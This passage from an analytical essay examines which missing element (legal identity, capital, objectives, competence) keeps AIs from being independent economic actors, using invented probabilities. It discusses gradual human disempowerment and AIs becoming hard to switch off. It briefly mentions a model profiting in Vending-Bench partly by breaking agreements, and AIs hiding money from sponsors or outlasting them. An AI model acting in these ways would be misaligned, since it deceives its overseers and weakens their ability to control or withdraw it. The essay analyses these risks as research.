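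Lippolis reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf object that the method can't handle a case in which both the supply of something and the demand for it are missing. This applies to AIs, because an AI with no lasting goal has no use for a bank account, and an AI that can't open one has little use for a ten-year business plan. The lack of AIs trying to open accounts therefore doesn't show that the banking rules are harmless to them, or that AIs would do much if the rules changed.

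People have worked hardest to get round the identity rules. They have tried cryptocurrency wallets, a company with no members and the incorporation of Manfred, although some of that effort comes from firms with a product to sell. But people also work around an AI's other limits, using escrow when it can't promise to pay, saved notes when it forgets its purpose, and baristas who notice that it has ordered too many eggs. Unlike a timer, which can fully replace a human who says "start", the identity workarounds keep failing at the same point, because bank accounts and tax numbers still need a human's name.

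Trading bots, which follow a fixed rule and have no staff or customers to manage, have handled large sums for years. Anthropic's office shop, with free premises and friendly customers, did better than the shop and café that served the public. Both examples suggest that competence is scarce, because results were better where the job was easier. If legal identity were the main obstacle for AI businesses in general, agents that trade only through cryptocurrency wallets should be ahead of the rest, but none is known to have covered its own costs without a sponsor.

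With a sponsor, then, the tests mostly point to competence. Without one they point to identity, on much thinner evidence.

### Who supplies each element

The costs in the table are rough. They come from the experiments and services described in earlier sections, and a different business could pay far more or less.

| Element | Usual supplier | Cost of supply | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
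| Capital | The sponsor | $21,000 for the café and $100,000 for the shop, plus later losses | The sponsor; a bank or court that freezes the account |
| Legal identity | The sponsor, through her own name or her company's | Some forms, fees and a selfie | The sponsor; the bank; officials who can suspend the company |
| Power to contract | The sponsor, whom the AI's agreements bind | Almost nothing at first, but she owes any damages | The sponsor; payment firms |
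| Persistent objectives | The sponsor's standing instructions, with saved notes | A sentence and some file storage | Anyone who can edit the files; the developer, by retiring the model |
| Self-initiated action | A scheduling program | About $29 a month for a run every half-hour at two cents each | Whoever controls the server or pays for the model |
| Business competence | The developer's model, with human staff to correct it | About $4,000 a month in AI fees for the shop, plus wages | The developer; the sponsor, by no longer paying |

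The legal elements cost little at first but can be expensive when something goes wrong. In the example of the late German manual, the sponsor spent almost nothing to let her AI make contracts, then owed a customer $7,200.

The sponsor also appears in every row of the last column, either directly or through what she pays for. An AI might replace one supplier, for example by moving to another model, but it would need a budget and permission to switch, and the sponsor normally controls both.

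### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows why the binding constraint changes when a sponsor arrives. Every number in it is invented. Suppose that, without a sponsor, an AI has these chances of having each element in place:

- capital 0.3
- legal identity 0.05
- power to contract 0.6
- persistent objectives 0.5
- self-initiated action 0.7

If the AI needs all five and they are independent of each other, the chance that it has them all is

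0.3 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.003,

or about three in a thousand. Supplying one element means replacing its number with 1. In the last column of the table, a sponsor has already supplied the first three.

| Element supplied next | Chance of all five without a sponsor | Chance of all five with a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0032 | 0.35 |
| Capital | 0.0105 | Already supplied |
| Legal identity | 0.0630 | Already supplied |
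| Power to contract | 0.0053 | Already supplied |
| Persistent objectives | 0.0063 | 0.70 |
| Self-initiated action | 0.0045 | 0.50 |

Without a sponsor, identity is the binding constraint, because supplying it raises the chance twentyfold. Supplying capital has the next largest effect, raising the chance just over threefold. With a sponsor, the largest remaining gap is a persistent objective, which doubles the chance from 0.35 to 0.70.

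The 0.35 is the probability that an AI has all five elements it needs to operate, including three that someone else provides and can withdraw. It is therefore not the probability that the AI is independent.

Closing one gap completely also isn't always the best plan. Lippolis reports a criticism from Francisco Rodríguez, who asked why a government shouldn't halve two constraints instead of removing one. Halving the gaps in both identity and capital would raise their chances to 0.525 and 0.65. The chance of having all five would then be 0.072, slightly higher than the 0.063 from closing the identity gap alone.

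### Testing the two assumptions

The elements aren't independent, since an AI without a legal identity can't make contracts for itself. If we assume instead that any AI with an identity can contract, the starting chance is 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.005, and supplying identity raises it to 0.105.

An identity should also make capital easier to get, since its holder can open an account and borrow. If it doubled the chance of having capital to 0.6, supplying identity would bring the total to 0.21. The increase is still twentyfold, because it depends only on how rare identity is, but the absolute gain is much larger than in the original model.

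Objectives and initiative look closer to independent, since the chemistry tutor and the trading bot each had one without the other.

The assumption that an AI needs every element is weaker still. An AI can earn cryptocurrency without a legal name, and a customer may accept escrow instead of a right to sue. Suppose such substitutes work for one in five of the AIs without an identity. The chance of getting past the identity obstacle rises from 0.05 to

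0.05 + (0.95 × 0.2) = 0.24.

Supplying a real identity then raises the total chance only about fourfold, not much more than supplying capital does. If the substitutes for a real identity worked in more than about 26% of cases, capital would become the binding constraint.

Whether substitutes are good enough depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI with only a wallet is not an independent economic actor, however much it earns, because it owns nothing. The substitutes matter more if the concern is what AIs might do rather than what they might own.

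### Why the answer might be law

Legal identity is the strongest candidate for the binding constraint on an AI that has lost its sponsor. Under present law, an AI can't get a legal identity however skilled or rich it is, so someone else would own anything it earned. Other obstacles tend to shrink as AI models improve, but better models don't change who can own property. In the adjusted model, gaining a legal identity also helps with capital and contracting.

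Lack of legal personhood is a much less convincing candidate for the binding constraint when an AI acts for a company. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes a founder who uses AI agents instead of hiring a team. One agent collects market data, another searches patents and builds a prototype, and a third prepares forecasts for investors. They might also buy data, license a patent, sign a non-disclosure agreement or seek a refund in court. Kolt calls such agents consumers of law, even though the law doesn't recognise them as persons. The contracts and any lawsuit would be in the company's name, so the business doesn't need its agents to be legal persons.

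Law restricts what an AI can own more than what it can do. New company forms would do little to change this, since the Argentine and Delaware bills both keep people or companies behind the AI. Rajagopalan's argument against relying on personhood supports the same conclusion.

### Why the answer might be competence

Luna's shop and Mona's café lost money even though their sponsor supplied all five elements, so the obvious suspect is the AIs' judgement.

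The model can also include competence. If an AI has a 0.1 chance of being good enough at business, which is another invented number, its chance of having everything with a sponsor falls from 0.35 to 0.035. Fixing its competence would raise that chance tenfold, while fixing its objectives would double it. Without a sponsor, identity would still be the binding constraint.

Profit also matters for independence. An AI that earned more than it cost would give other people a reason to sponsor it if its current sponsor left, much as a good employee can find another job.

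This answer may quickly go out of date. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which almost all the language models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximisation problems. Those were older models, and Claude Opus 5 has since made large profits in the Vending-Bench simulation, though partly by breaking agreements. Lippolis notes that it is hard to predict with growth diagnostics which constraint will bind later, and such forecasts matter most for competence. Competence could be the binding constraint this year and a minor one in two years, while the rules on opening a bank account stay the same.

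A skilled AI may also fail to make a profit because of high rents and competition from equally skilled AIs. "Competence and profit" therefore combines two constraints, and better models will directly remove only the first.

### Why the answer might be objectives

Suppose a very capable AI had a company, a bank account and a scheduler that started it every half-hour. Without a lasting goal, it would have no reason to save this month's profit, and each session might take the business in a new direction. A sponsor can provide money and a legal name in an afternoon, but can't be sure how a model will act on a goal. Hadfield and Koh point to research that challenges the idea that language models have stable, steerable preferences. Experiments on goal drift also found that several models continued a predecessor's mistakes instead of following their own instructions.

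However, an instruction is easy to supply, and newer models followed one through thirty simulated quarters when they started with a clean record. "Build a profitable translation business" is enough to direct years of work if the AI receives it every session. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether an AI lacks persistence or competence. Luna may have lost track of its attendance policy because it managed its files poorly, even though its goal was stable.

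If an AI takes its goal from a sponsor, the sponsor still controls the direction of the business. That matters for judging whether the AI is independent, but a customer, competitor or victim will seldom notice whether it chose its own goal. The lack of an objective is most likely to be the binding constraint for an AI that has lost its sponsor and has completed, or outgrown, the last thing she asked for.

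### Why the answer might be nothing

The fourth answer, unlike the other three, is that no missing element holds AIs back. People keep supplying what AIs lack because it suits them, so AIs may come to control much of the economy without having any of the elements themselves. The best-known argument of this kind is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in small steps, without any AI seeking power.

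The argument is that the economy serves human needs because firms need people as workers and customers. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI takes over most of the work, wages fall, and so does the consumer spending that guides what firms produce. AIs also start making decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. People could still live comfortably from shares or state payments while losing their say over where resources go. In a worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

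Competition drives each step. The sponsor of the translation AI might begin by approving every quote. A rival's AI answers customers in seconds, so she lets hers send quotes below $500, then below $5,000. Next she lets it choose the freelance proofreaders, and later the AI services that replace them. By the third year, she signs a tax return she doesn't fully understand. The company has owned everything throughout, and she could have cancelled the AI's card at any time. The AI still clearly fails the account test and the withdrawal test, but it now makes nearly all the decisions.

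Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend won't be enough, because every AI in this scenario could follow its instructions perfectly. They also expect resistance to be difficult, because firms that profit from AI can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this story includes only the feedback that speeds the process up, but people also push back. They interpret what is happening to them and act on it, sometimes before the harm arrives, as when customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their savings and cause the failure. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. A society that slides into losing control without organised opposition would be unusual in history.

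Some evidence already supports Jedlička's view. Argentina's government agreed to amend its bill after weeks of objections, and Delaware's draft had no sponsor in the legislature by mid-November. But both were public proposals with published text that people could oppose, whereas a business owner can raise an AI's spending limit from $500 to $5,000 without a public hearing. Opposition will therefore probably slow new legal forms for AI more than it slows ordinary delegation, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument remains a forecast, since no economy has yet delegated much to AI, and the AI-run shops still depend heavily on their staff.

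### When support becomes hard to withdraw

An AI whose sponsor supplies what it needs by default starts out dependent on her. She can take away anything she provides, and an AI that has never had to find its own customers or server may be unable to replace them. On this view, a sponsor's generosity delays the AI's independence.

But dependence can grow in the other direction as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the translation company makes $40,000 a year and its AI costs $900 a month. The sponsor has forgotten how to run the business, and a human manager would cost $5,000 a month. Replacing the AI would add

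12 × ($5,000 − $900) = $49,200

a year to her costs and turn the profit into a loss of $9,200. She can still switch the AI off whenever she likes, but she would probably have to close the company. If a rival firm used the same kind of AI, her customers could go there the next day.

The loss of human skill would make this worse over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work they think AI will soon do. A sponsor who wanted to replace her AI in ten years might find that few people had learned to manage a translation company.

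Affection could have a similar effect. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that spends decades talking to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, or a small community whose AI has taught its children for generations. The great-grandchildren might see the AI as an ancestor and feel a duty to maintain it. It would own nothing and might earn nothing, but other relatives could seriously object if one of them proposed to stop paying for the server.

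Support is also harder to withdraw when no single person provides it. If a thousand customers each paid a small subscription to a company whose charter nobody could amend alone, any one of them could leave without ending the business. The AI would still depend on a model developer, unless it could run on a model whose weights it had stored on several servers.

These changes would make the AI more secure and help it pass the withdrawal test, but it would still fail the account test because its earnings would legally belong to the company or the family. Owners who found their AI hard to replace would have some reason to accept legal changes that gave it more rights, but they might just as easily fight to keep its profits.

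### Computer use without persistent goals

If an AI can use a computer as well as a person, a lack of persistent goals is real protection against it building up wealth for its own purposes. An AI that stops caring about anything when a task ends is unlikely to save money for years, hide it from its sponsor or plan to outlast her. But this does not by itself show that the AI poses little risk overall.

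It protects much less against other harms. A sponsor can supply the goal, and a capable AI will follow a fraudster's instructions as well as an honest founder's. An AI can also do serious damage within a single task, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Humans could lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if no AI had a lasting goal. Each system could finish its task and keep no memory of it. The process would continue because companies have to beat their rivals every quarter and people keep renewing the AIs' permissions.

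A theoretical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, goes further by leaving motives out. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell which machines are mutants. The mutants spread until the economy produces only more machines and human consumption falls to zero. Since the machines in the model have no goals, removing AIs' long-term goals wouldn't weaken this result. Better identification of AI systems would, because the result, which is extreme, depends on buyers being unable to spot a mutant.
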